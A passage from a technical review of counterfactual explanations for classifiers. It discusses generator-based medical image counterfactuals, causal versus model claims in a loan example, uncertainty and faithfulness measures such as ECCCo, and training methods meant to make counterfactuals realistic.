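Almost all of these methods depend on a second network to generate the images. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. It is hard to tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier's decision rule, what the generator learned about how images look, or an accident of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) contains a similar warning about encoders that do not match the classifier.

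The heart measurements by Singla and colleagues illustrate the problem. Radiologists divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and a ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. The GAN's counterfactuals for "enlarged heart" had significantly higher ratios than the original X-rays. From this, they concluded that the classifier uses clinically relevant features. But the discriminator had learned from real X-rays sorted by the classifier's score, and those with high scores tend to show large hearts, so the generator would learn to draw large hearts even if the classifier were responding to something else that often accompanies them.

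Singla and colleagues' GAN could also hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Its training penalises the loss of pacemakers and other devices, so that the counterfactual still looks like the same patient. If a classifier relied on chest tubes, the GAN would tend to preserve the tubes and change the decision by altering something else. Singla and colleagues checked separately whether pacemakers and similar objects mattered to their classifier, and found that they had little effect.

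Kelly and colleagues propose a method that needs no generator. It starts from an image that the classifier calls healthy:

1. Find the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Find the smallest set of pixels in that image that is enough for the "diseased" decision, by covering up parts of it and checking the classifier's output.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image, usually at the position of those pixels.
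4. Move the pixel values in the rectangle step by step towards values from the diseased image, and stop when the classifier changes its decision. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

They tested this on brain scans and skin lesions, and compared it with a GAN and a diffusion model. On the brain scans, the better version of their method changed the decision for 85% of images within a tight limit on visual difference. The GAN also changed most decisions, but its images were far from the originals and suspiciously similar to each other. On skin lesions, their method changed the decision for 67% of images within a somewhat looser limit, but the GAN and diffusion model did better when larger changes were allowed.

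The method removes the second black box but brings back the problem of adversarial examples. It takes the brightness values from the diseased image but not their arrangement, so the rectangle need not look like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this, arguing that an auditor wants to know what the classifier labels as disease and that a meaningless patch which changes the decision is a useful discovery. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but such a patch doesn't show whether the classifier would detect a real tumour. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested the images with clinicians.

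The best defense of using a generator is that the finished image can be tested on the classifier. If the classifier's decision changes, that is a fact about the classifier, however the image was made. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires this test. A simpler stand-in for the classifier may help to choose the changes, but a counterfactual counts only if the real classifier changes its decision and the intended part of the image has changed. TraCE could meet the first requirement by encoding each finished X-ray again and running the predictor on the result. Its encoder is already part of the classifier it explains, so only the decoder comes from outside the classifier.

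If several features of an X-ray change at once and the classifier's decision changes, we still can't tell which feature caused it. To find out, we have to change one feature at a time, for example by widening the heart and leaving the rest of the X-ray alone. In pathology, *CPathOGen* (2026) describes a generator with controls for the layout and shape of structures in stained tissue, which its developers use to produce test images for other classifiers. With controls like these, how the generator typically depicts a disease matters less, because the experimenter decides what changes.

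By contrast, *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves out the classifier and compares images of healthy people and patients directly, because counterfactuals guided by a classifier inherit its shortcuts and calibration errors. This may give a better picture of the disease, but someone auditing a classifier needs to see those errors.

Checking the finished images also cannot reveal that a classifier relies on features the generator never produces. If the generator's training images contained no chest tubes, every counterfactual could pass the check while the classifier's reliance on tubes stayed hidden. Kelly and colleagues' method has a milder version of this problem because it can only use the diseased images in its reference collection.

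## Whether a confident counterfactual describes the model or the world

Running the classifier on a finished counterfactual shows how the classifier treats that input, but people often read more into a counterfactual than that. Suppose a bank trained its model on past borrowers to predict who will repay, and tells the refused applicant that the model would have approved her at £45,000. She could take this to mean any of the following:

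- The model would approve the same application with an income of £45,000.
- Real borrowers who repay have applications like that one.
- Raising her income to £45,000 would make her more likely to repay.

The bank can check the claim about the model by running the model once more. A confidence threshold of 99% strengthens this claim because approval is then no longer borderline. Searches for low uncertainty also aim to support the claim about real borrowers, but even very low uncertainty doesn't support the claim about causes.

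### Why low uncertainty does not establish a cause

In the pets example, Freiesleben supposes that pet ownership correlates with repayment in the bank's records, perhaps because pets are expensive and their owners tend to have more money. In an invented set of 1,000 past borrowers, 500 are wealthy, and 400 of those have pets, compared with 100 of the other 500. Wealthy borrowers repay 90% of the time and the others 50%, whether or not they have pets.

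The form has a question about pets but none about wealth. Of the 500 borrowers with pets, 410 repay, so a calibrated model gives them an 82% probability of repaying. Of the 500 without pets, 290 repay, so they get 58%. If an applicant who is not wealthy buys a dog, her predicted probability rises from 58% to 82%, but her real probability stays at 50%.

More records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the 82%. The members of an ensemble would all predict it, so the epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. The counterfactual is also plausible, since most borrowers with pets do repay. But the same records could arise whether owning a pet makes people repay or wealth explains both the pets and the repayments. To tell which is true, the bank needs causal knowledge, such as knowing that wealth explains both, or an experiment that gives pets to randomly chosen borrowers.

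*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (Altmeyer, 2026) describes students who work hard for credentials that get them into university but do not improve their chances of finishing the degree. Researchers call this gaming the model, though the students may be acting in good faith.

Even if a higher income helps people repay, the counterfactual changes one entry on the form and holds the others fixed. Freiesleben points out that an applicant needs time to raise her salary and pay off a loan. She may be five years older when she applies again. The model may then refuse her because of her age, or the bank may have replaced the model.

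Sokol and colleagues do not model causes in their work on uncertainty. They argue that doing so is often infeasible, and that a counterfactual can instead be required to be plausible and to change only features that people can change. These two requirements rule out some useless advice, such as becoming younger. But the misleading counterfactual meets both, because the applicant can buy a dog and many real borrowers have one.

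For X-rays, the causal claim makes little sense because the cloudy patches are an effect of the disease. A counterfactual with clear lungs shows what the classifier would label as normal, but not which treatment would clear the lungs.

### When a counterfactual is an adversarial example

Whether a counterfactual is also an adversarial example depends on the world as well as the model. Freiesleben argues that researchers have struggled to separate the two because they start from the formula that produces both, and proposes definitions that add what the formula lacks. For a model $f$, a query $x$ and a distance $d$:

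- An *alternative* is any input $x'$ with $f(x')\neq f(x)$.
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative for which $d(x,x')$ is as small as possible.
- An *adversarial* is an alternative within some chosen distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the model misclassifies, so that $f(x')$ differs from the true label of $x'$.

A perfect image classifier always gives the right answer, so it has no adversarial examples. It still has counterfactuals, because for any image of a 3 there is a nearest image that it classifies as something else.

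Freiesleben rejects the idea that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ only in purpose. An attacker may want realistic inputs because they are harder to detect, and an applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank. The same formula, which looks for the nearest input with a different label, tends to give adversarial examples for images. The space of possible images is vast, the training images fill very little of it, and those of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different label is probably unlike anything in the training data. Tables have fewer features with simpler relationships between them, and distance measures that favour changing only a few features often preserve those relationships.

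No confidence threshold can rule out adversarials under these definitions, because the search uses the model's output but not the true label. If the classifier is 99% confident that a slightly altered 3 is an 8, the image is still an adversarial. An image of pure noise is not an adversarial, because it has no true label.

The definitions are harder to apply to loans because nobody has recorded whether a person with the altered application would repay. The bank would have to estimate the true label, probably with another model.

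The requirement that a counterfactual be as close as possible to the original input also affects what people conclude from it. Freiesleben imagines two alternatives that are identical except that the more distant one also changes the applicant's gender. Gender has no effect on the decision, but someone who sees only the more distant alternative would think it did. Under this requirement, the points that Schut and colleagues' search and TraCE return are usually not counterfactuals, because they lie beyond the nearest change of class.

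One could treat "approved with at least 99% confidence" as a separate target class. Freiesleben allows for a similar case, in which an applicant wants to be a premium customer and so needs a larger change than approval alone would require. The nearest point that reaches the 99% target would be a true counterfactual, but neither search is guaranteed to find it. A developer can at least undo the changes one at a time and drop any that do not affect the confidence.

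### Testing uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

Low uncertainty supports the claim about real data only if uncertainty rises for unfamiliar inputs. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) tested several uncertainty measures with a network trained on MNIST digits. They gave it more digits, along with FashionMNIST images, which have the same size and format but show clothes. A good measure should give high uncertainty for the clothes.

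The network's ordinary probabilities failed this test. It was often about 99% sure that a shirt was an 8. Delaney and colleagues got better results from the *trust score*, which compares distances to the training data:

$$\text{trust score}=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

A score of 1 means the image is equally far from both. The clothes had significantly lower trust scores than the digits. Images that a standard outlier detector flagged as unfamiliar averaged 0.971, and the rest averaged 1.319. The trust score had a correlation of about 0.78 with the average probability over 100 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

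The only network output the trust score uses is the predicted class, so an overconfident network cannot raise the score just by outputting higher probabilities. But the score does not distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. An image very far from all the training data scores about 1 because it is almost equally far from every class, and an ordinary digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 also scores about 1. With a correlation of 0.78, the two measures can also disagree on some images.

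In a second experiment, Delaney and colleagues took digits that the network had misclassified and looked for counterfactuals that it would classify correctly. They compared a search like the 2017 one, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and a method that retrieves the nearest training image from the target class.

The retrieved images had an average probability of about 0.93 under Monte Carlo dropout, compared with about 0.67 for the prototype method's images. The prototype images were often blurry, and their average trust score of 0.977 means they were slightly closer to another class than to the predicted one. The 2017-style search produced images with almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals because it barely changed them.

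A retrieved counterfactual is a real digit, so it is certain to look like one. The trust score also favours retrieval because it measures distance to the training images. But the retrieved image differs from the query in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affect the network's prediction. Delaney and colleagues note that nobody knows how close to the query a good counterfactual needs to be, because researchers have done too little testing with users.

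### How the type of model affects uncertainty

Two banks with identical records can get very different uncertainty estimates for the same applicant if they use different types of model. Sokol and colleagues illustrate this with a point far from any data. Its class is fairly certain if a bank considers only linear classifiers, but uncertain if it also considers quadratic ones, which can have curved boundaries.

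Suppose that all past borrowers earned between £20,000 and £60,000, and let $x$ be income in thousands of pounds. Two possible formulas for the model's score are

$$s_1=0.1\,(x-40),\qquad s_2=0.1\,(x-40)-0.001\,(x-40)^2$$

At £60,000, the first gives an 88% probability of repayment and the second 83%, so the two are hard to tell apart using the records. At £200,000, the first gives almost 100% and the second almost 0%. An ensemble that contains both has close to the maximum possible epistemic uncertainty there. An ensemble of linear models has almost none, because every linear model that fits the records slopes upwards.

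The linear models may well be right, since there are good reasons to expect people with incomes of £200,000 a year to repay. But their low uncertainty comes from the assumption that the score is linear, not from any record of such borrowers. In general, stricter assumptions give lower uncertainty. A 99% threshold therefore means less for a linear model than for an ensemble of flexible models that could have disagreed.

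A flexible type of model does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. An ensemble contains only a few of the functions that fit the data, and if its members have the same design and training, they may extrapolate in the same way. Hein and colleagues showed that ReLU networks can extrapolate with very high confidence.

In *How Does Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Correlate with the Plausibility of Counterfactual Explanations*, Nikolov (2024) trained ten copies of each of several models and compared the average entropy of each copy's counterfactuals with their average distance from real members of the target class. For plain networks on MNIST, the correlation was 0.98, so copies with more uncertain counterfactuals tended to have less plausible ones. On the German Credit data, the relationship reversed, with a correlation of −0.75.

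For ensembles, the correlation was 0.87 on Californian house prices, 0.51 on MNIST and −0.23 on German Credit. With ten copies, correlations weaker than about 0.63 could easily be due to chance. The experiment compares copies of a model, so it does not show whether the more confident of two counterfactuals from the same copy is more plausible. But the negative correlation is a reason to check plausibility separately for each dataset.

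### Faithfulness to the model

Researchers usually respond to implausible counterfactuals by improving the search. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues argue that the model may be at fault, and that a good explanation should show when it is. Their method, ECCCo, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024.

Three search methods produce different images when they turn a 9 into a 7 for an ordinary network that classifies handwritten digits. Wachter and colleagues' search returns an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. Schut and colleagues' search, which relies on good uncertainty estimates that this network lacks, returns something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder, returns a convincing 7. The network gives all three images a very high probability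 of being a 7, so validity (whether the network assigns the target class) cannot determine which image best represents what the network has learned.

To answer that question, Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility and *faithfulness* in parallel:

$$\text{plausible: } x'\sim p(x\mid y'),\qquad \text{faithful: } x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y')$$

A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class $y'$, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the model, with weights $\theta$, has learned for that class.

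A classifier predicts labels from inputs, so it isn't obvious that it has learned any distribution of inputs. Energy-based modelling provides one by treating the logit for a class as a score for how typical an input is of that class. The *energy* is the negative of this logit, and inputs with low energy are more probable:

$$E_\theta(x\mid y')=-\,\mathrm{logit}_{y'}(x),\qquad p_\theta(x\mid y')\propto e^{-E_\theta(x\mid y')}$$

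A weakness of this definition is that two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every input can have different faithful counterfactuals. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes no probability and no decision. But it changes the energy, and so which inputs count as faithful.

Ordinary training leaves $g$ almost unconstrained, but *joint energy models* learn to generate examples as well as classify them. Their training lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of generated ones. Faithfulness, as Altmeyer and colleagues define it, therefore has a much firmer basis for these models than for ordinary classifiers.

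### ECCCo's search

ECCCo looks for the $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell(f,x',y')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,E_\theta(x'\mid y')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises missing the target, and $d$ keeps the counterfactual close to the query. The energy term is meant to make the counterfactual faithful. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty, which ECCCo measures with *conformal prediction*.

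Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It takes labelled examples that the model has not trained on and computes, for each one, one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. It then finds a cut-off $\hat q$ that is at least as large as, for example, 90% of the results. The set for a new input contains every label whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.7, an input with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, and one with 0.95 and 0.05 gets only the first.

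A count of labels jumps as the input changes, so ECCCo uses a smooth version, as Learn-by-Calibrating does for its intervals:

$$\Omega(x')=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_{y}\mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\frac{\hat q-s(x',y)}{T}\Bigr)-\kappa\Bigr),\qquad s(x',y)=1-p(y\mid x')$$

The constant $T$ controls how smooth the function is, and $\kappa$ is 0 or 1. With $\kappa=1$ and $T=0.1$, the penalty is about 0.74 for the input with two labels and 0.07 for the input with one.

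The paper's appendix reverses two of these signs. It gives the energy as the logit instead of its negative, which would push the counterfactual away from the target class, and its smooth formula would count unlikely labels instead of likely ones. The main text defines the energy correctly.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the sets contain the true label about 90% of the time for new cases like those used to set the cut-off. Like calibration, this guarantee does not extend to counterfactuals, because the search selects them for the model's output. The sets also depend on the model's probabilities, so the shirt that Delaney and colleagues' network classified as an 8 with 99% confidence would get a set with a single label and almost no penalty.

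Unlike TraCE, ECCCo works with any finished classifier that has gradients, as long as some labelled data are available for the cut-off.

### Measuring faithfulness

To score faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples from the model's own distribution. They start with a random input and repeatedly update it:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\phi}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y')+\sigma r_j$$

The gradient lowers the energy, and $r_j$ is random noise. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to these generated examples. *Implausibility* is the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the target class. Both metrics use straight-line distance for tables and a measure of structural difference for images.

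Both scores favor points in the middle of a class, because these have a lower average distance to the members than a typical member does. If a class has many features and a bell-shaped distribution, a real member scores about 40% worse than the point at the class average. An averaged, slightly unnatural counterfactual can therefore look more plausible than a real example.

The unfaithfulness score also favours ECCCo. Altmeyer and colleagues generate examples with a step size of $\phi=2$, which requires noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, for the examples to follow the model's distribution. They follow common practice and set the standard deviation to 0.01. With so little noise, the examples settle near points of very low energy, and ECCCo is the only method in the comparison that lowers the energy directly.

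### Results for ordinary and generative classifiers

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets: three artificial, three tabular datasets about credit or house prices, and two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. The classifiers were ordinary neural networks, joint energy models, ensembles of five models of either type and, for images, the convolutional network LeNet-5. They explained 100 queries per run, with 50 runs for the artificial and tabular data and 10 for the images. All searches ran until the gradient was close to zero, without stopping at a confidence threshold.

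They also tested ECCCo+, which searches only along the main directions in which the data vary. The table gives the averages for Californian house prices. Lower is better in every column except validity.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Distance from query | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Wachter and colleagues | 4.06 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary ensemble | Schut and colleagues | 4.02 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
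| Ordinary ensemble | REVISE | 3.98 | 0.61 | 5.42 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 3.71 | 1.98 | 4.77 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo+ | 3.92 | 1.25 | 4.22 | 0.97 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Wachter and colleagues | 1.72 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Joint energy ensemble | Schut and colleagues | 1.61 | 1.13 | 3.08 | 1.00 |
| Joint energy ensemble | REVISE | 1.42 | 0.63 | 5.29 | 0.62 |
| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
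| Joint energy ensemble | ECCCo+ | 1.29 | 0.62 | 3.41 | 1.00 |

ECCCo's counterfactuals were the least plausible of all with the ordinary ensemble, but almost as plausible as REVISE's with the joint energy ensemble. REVISE's counterfactuals had nearly the same implausibility for both classifiers, 0.61 and 0.63, so someone who judged the classifiers by them would see little difference.

This experiment is the best evidence for the paper's central claim, that counterfactuals should look plausible only if the model has learned plausible patterns. Part of the claim is true by definition, because faithful counterfactuals must be plausible if the model's distribution matches the real one. The experiment adds evidence that ECCCo can detect in practice whether a model has learned such patterns, since the way joint energy models are trained gives an independent reason to expect a better match.

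Learning plausible patterns did not make the classifiers more accurate. The joint energy ensemble had 86% accuracy, compared with 88% for the ordinary ensemble. On MNIST, a single joint energy model had 84% accuracy, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. Implausible counterfactuals are therefore a poor indicator of a model's accuracy on familiar cases, though they may still indicate problems with unfamiliar ones.

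The results on other data are mixed. Two of the artificial datasets show the same pattern as the house price data. On the third, where the classes form circles, ECCCo's counterfactuals for the joint energy model were no more plausible than those from Wachter and colleagues' search, and only 53% of ECCCo's were valid. On the Give Me Some Credit data, with a joint energy ensemble, REVISE's counterfactuals were more faithful than ECCCo's (1.05 compared with 1.29, where lower scores are more faithful).

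On MNIST, the unfaithfulness scores for an ordinary network ranged only from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE, though the differences were consistent across runs. ECCCo's counterfactuals had an implausibility of 0.420, compared with 0.306 for ECCCo+, although both methods explained the same network. How plausible a counterfactual looks therefore depends on the space the method searches as well as on what the model has learned.

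An implausible result could also come from the energy term. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots unless they restrain this term. For the ordinary ensemble on house prices, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more than four times as far from the query as those from Wachter and colleagues' search. Some of their implausibility may come from the weights chosen in the search objective rather than a fault in the model.

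"Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals" concludes that reducing uncertainty is important for making counterfactuals faithful, but its house-price results don't support this. Removing ECCCo's conformal term, which penalises uncertainty, changed unfaithfulness by 0.01 for both ensembles and left implausibility the same. With only the energy term removed, the ordinary ensemble's implausibility was 1.16, the same as with Wachter and colleagues' search, so penalising this kind of uncertainty did not bring the counterfactuals closer to real data here.

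The appendix also includes an earlier version of ECCCo that penalised distance to the generated examples instead of energy. Without those penalties, the two versions should be the same search. For the ordinary ensemble, their distances and implausibility are identical, but their unfaithfulness is 1.24 in one row and 4.05 in the other. The two unfaithfulness scores must come from different calculations or different generated examples, so scores can safely be compared only within the same group of methods.

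### Evidence for auditors and advice for applicants

Auditors have good reason to want faithful counterfactuals. Suppose the bank's model gives its best scores to applicants with twelve pets. A search through the latent space of real applications would rarely produce such an application. It might instead find that a higher income also leads to approval, and the auditor would learn nothing about the pets. Altmeyer calls "inducing plausibility at all costs" misguided because it can make an untrustworthy model look trustworthy. A decoder does not always hide faults, though, since TraCE exposed the word planted in its X-rays.

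The refused applicant has different needs. Freiesleben argues that people who want guidance need a realistic alternative within their reach. A counterfactual with twelve pets may be perfectly faithful to the model, but as advice it is useless or encourages her to lie on the form. If the model would also approve her with a higher income and typical savings, that counterfactual helps her even though it does not reveal the model's fault. It also remains useful if the bank later removes the question about pets.

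Another argument for realistic advice concerns its collective effects. Altmeyer simulated what happens when many people follow counterfactuals and the bank retrains its model on the results. The models got worse, and on one credit dataset the average F-score, a measure of classification performance, fell by more than ten percentage points. Altmeyer concludes that counterfactuals should fit the real data as closely as possible, so that people who follow them resemble the real target class. But the simulation assumes that following a valid counterfactual causes a person to really join that class. If people had only bought a dog, without becoming more likely to repay, even the most realistic advice would leave the bank with more unpaid loans.

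Realistic advice also has to be valid, meaning that it reaches the target class. On the house-price data, REVISE produced the most plausible counterfactuals for the ordinary ensemble, but about a quarter of them were invalid, so a lender would have to check each one before sending it out.

An applicant may need both kinds of counterfactual, one to contest the decision and another to get a different decision next time. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, the counterfactuals that changed a student's race exposed a bias but were useless as advice. Holding race fixed in the search would have given the student more practical suggestions but hidden the grounds for a complaint.

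The conflict shrinks when the model has learned realistic patterns. For the joint energy ensemble, ECCCo+ counterfactuals were as plausible as those from REVISE, stayed closer to the query and always reached the target class. An auditor and an applicant could then use the same counterfactual, which is one reason to train classifiers on their own counterfactuals.

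## Training classifiers so that their counterfactuals are realistic

A better search can avoid suggesting that a refused applicant list twelve pets, but the bank's model will still approve anyone who does. Since 2020, researchers have also tried to change the model itself by using counterfactuals in its training.

### Training for recourse

Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, wanted everyone whom a model refuses to have *recourse*, meaning a change within their reach that would reverse the decision. Their method turns adversarial training around. Instead of teaching the model to resist the most damaging small change to an input, Ross and colleagues look for the most helpful change and train the model to approve the person who makes it:

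$$\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,1\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, 1 stands for approval, and $\Delta$ contains the changes a person could make, such as working more hours. The added loss is small if at least one of these changes leads to approval. On the Adult census data, where a high income stands in for repaying a loan, the share of refused people with recourse rose from 21% to 50%, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 78.7%.

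The added loss is also small if the model gives almost everyone the favourable decision. This seems to have happened on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. After training, every defendant with an unfavourable decision had recourse, compared with 58% before. But the published rates imply that the share of defendants who received the favourable decision rose from 72% to about 98%. The model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 56.5%, close to the roughly 56% it would have achieved by giving everyone the favourable decision.

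Ross and colleagues can also set the approval threshold on held-out data so that, with 95% probability, at least 95% of people are approved or have recourse. This guarantee covers only the model's decision. As they point out, someone may get the loan and still fail to repay it. To check whether the changed records looked real, they trained other classifiers to tell them from genuine ones. These classifiers were right 47% to 56% of the time, about as often as guessing. However, the method could change at most two features per record, by up to 0.75 standard deviations each, so it had little room to make the records unrealistic. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) extends this kind of training to tree-based models.

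### Training a generator alongside the predictor

Ross and colleagues' model still needs a separate search to find each counterfactual. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, train a network that makes predictions together with one that writes the counterfactuals. For each training example they add up three losses:

$$\lambda_1(y-\hat y_x)^2+\lambda_2\bigl(\hat y_x-(1-\hat y_{x'})\bigr)^2+\lambda_3\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2$$

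where $\hat y_x$ and $\hat y_{x'}$ are the predicted probabilities for the query and the counterfactual. The losses penalise wrong predictions, invalid counterfactuals and distance. Because the gradients for accuracy and validity tend to point in opposite directions, CounterNet updates its weights twice for each batch, once for accuracy and once for the counterfactuals.

The validity loss is lowest when the probabilities for the query and its counterfactual add up to 100%. An applicant with a 27% probability of approval should get a counterfactual at 73%, but one at 45% should get a counterfactual at only 55%, so the applicants closest to approval get the least confident advice.

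On six tabular datasets, at least 98.7% of CounterNet's counterfactuals were valid, and its accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points below that of a network trained only to predict. On the Adult data, CounterNet produced a counterfactual in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for Wachter and colleagues' search. But no part of the loss favours plausible counterfactuals. The second update also changes the predictor's weights, so the predictor can learn to assign the desired class to whatever the generator produces.

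### Correcting an overconfident classifier

In *Augmentation by Counterfactual Explanation*, Singla, Murali and colleagues (2023) use counterfactuals to lower an existing classifier's confidence. Their GAN, like the one that redrew X-rays, redraws an image to match a requested probability, for example 60% cat and 40% dog. They then train the classifier for a few more rounds on 70% real images and 30% redrawn ones labelled with the requested probabilities. The classifier should learn to change its output gradually between the classes.

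If the GAN always produced images to which the classifier assigned exactly the requested probability, training on them would teach the classifier nothing, since its outputs would already match the targets. The benefit must come from images where the two probabilities differ, which likely occur where the classifier jumps abruptly from one class to the other.

On skin lesions, retraining raised the share of ambiguous images detected by the classifier's uncertainty from 21% to 72%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the other images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 81.2%. Nobody had labelled the ambiguous images, so Singla and colleagues used the ones another network was most uncertain about. For types of lesion missing from the training data, detection rose only from 8.7% to 11.0%. It rose much more for images that show no lesion at all, but the GAN's discriminator detects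 those, not the classifier. The experiments support retraining as a way to make predictions more cautious near the boundary, but much less as a way to get high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which a counterfactual search also needs.

### Adversarial training on images and tables

Schut and colleagues found that adversarial training made their counterfactuals for digits more plausible. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) tested whether this also holds for tabular data. For MNIST and for Californian house prices, Senthilkumar trained one ordinary network and three with increasingly strong adversarial examples, then generated two sets of counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal term. For one set, the search stopped as soon as the target's probability passed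 50%. For the other, it continued until the gradient of the loss was almost zero.

The table gives the average distance from each counterfactual to its 100 nearest real neighbours in the target class. Lower distances indicate more plausible counterfactuals, but the MNIST and house-price scores are based on different distance measures, so they cannot be compared with each other.

| Training | MNIST, at the boundary | MNIST, beyond it | House prices, at the boundary | House prices, beyond it |
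|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.437 | 0.390 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Weak adversary | 0.416 | 0.262 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Medium adversary | 0.411 | 0.236 | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Strong adversary | 0.412 | 0.221 | 1.20 | 2.76 |

On MNIST, training against stronger adversaries produced more plausible counterfactuals beyond the decision boundary. On house prices, adversarial training made counterfactuals more plausible at the boundary but less plausible beyond it. Continuing past the boundary improved plausibility for every MNIST network but reduced it for every house-price network, so searching further into the target class does not always bring counterfactuals closer to real data.

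Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs the network scores as most typical away from the real houses. A small change to every pixel leaves a digit recognisable, but a similarly small change to tabular data can produce a different house, which still keeps the old label during training. The strongest adversary cut accuracy on house prices from 85.7% to 77.1%, but on MNIST only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

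### How Counterfactual Training works

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, combine adversarial examples with a direct comparison between counterfactuals and real data. Their method places no restrictions on the network's design, provided that it has gradients. Each pass through the training data has these steps:

1. Draw a set of training examples as queries. Give each a random target class and a random real example $x^+$ of that class.
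2. Search for a counterfactual $x'$ for each query, and stop when the target's probability reaches a threshold or the steps run out. In the main experiments, the search is ECCCo without its conformal term.
3. From each search, also save an unfinished counterfactual $\tilde x$. This is the last point at which every feature was still within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its original value.
4. Update the network's weights using the ordinary training data, the finished and unfinished counterfactuals, and the real examples.

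With $E_\theta$ for the energy, the negative of the target's logit, the loss for one example is

$$\begin{aligned}&\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y')-E_\theta(x'\mid y')\bigr]\\&+\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\ell\bigl(f(\tilde x),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\bigl[E_\theta(x^+\mid y')^2+E_\theta(x'\mid y')^2\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

The *classification loss*, $\ell(f(x),y)$, is the usual penalty for wrong predictions.

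The *contrastive term*, with weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}$, raises the target's logit at the real example and lowers it at the counterfactual. This changes the model, not the existing counterfactual, so that later searches should end nearer to real data. In a linear model, each step changes the weight of feature $d$ in the target's logit in proportion to $x^+_d-x'_d$. If real successful applicants earn more than the counterfactual ones, the weight on income increases. Once counterfactuals and real examples have the same distribution, these changes cancel out on average.

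The *adversarial term*, with weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}$, trains the classifier to give the unfinished counterfactual the query's original label. The search already passes through such points, so using them adds almost no computation.

The *energy penalty*, with weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}$, stops the network from lowering the loss forever by pushing the logits of the real example and the counterfactual further apart. If only the contrastive term and this penalty acted, the logits would settle at $\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}/(2\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}})$ for the real example and the negative of that for the counterfactual. For example, they would be 1 and −1 with $\lambda_{\mathrm{div}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{reg}} = 0.25$. In tests on artificial data, too small a penalty usually made counterfactuals less plausible.

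The threshold in step 2 is usually low. Altmeyer and colleagues chose 0.5 for seven of their nine datasets, 0.75 for Adult and 0.9 for one artificial dataset. A higher threshold left many searches unfinished, which gave the contrastive term fewer examples. Training therefore relies mostly on counterfactuals that have only just reached the target class, rather than confident ones.

### Protecting features that people cannot change

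A refused applicant cannot change her age, so the search holds it fixed, both in training and afterwards. But if she is 25 and the real successful applicant is 50, the contrastive term would make the classifier give age more weight towards approval, even though the search could not change the counterfactual's age.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore set the real applicant's age equal to the counterfactual's before they compute the term. This makes the age difference zero, so in a linear model the term no longer changes the weight of age. Training then has to make the counterfactuals realistic through the remaining features, which should matter more relative to age. Applicants should therefore need smaller changes to those features to get approval. If a feature can only increase, such as years of education, they set the two values equal only when matching the real example would require a decrease.

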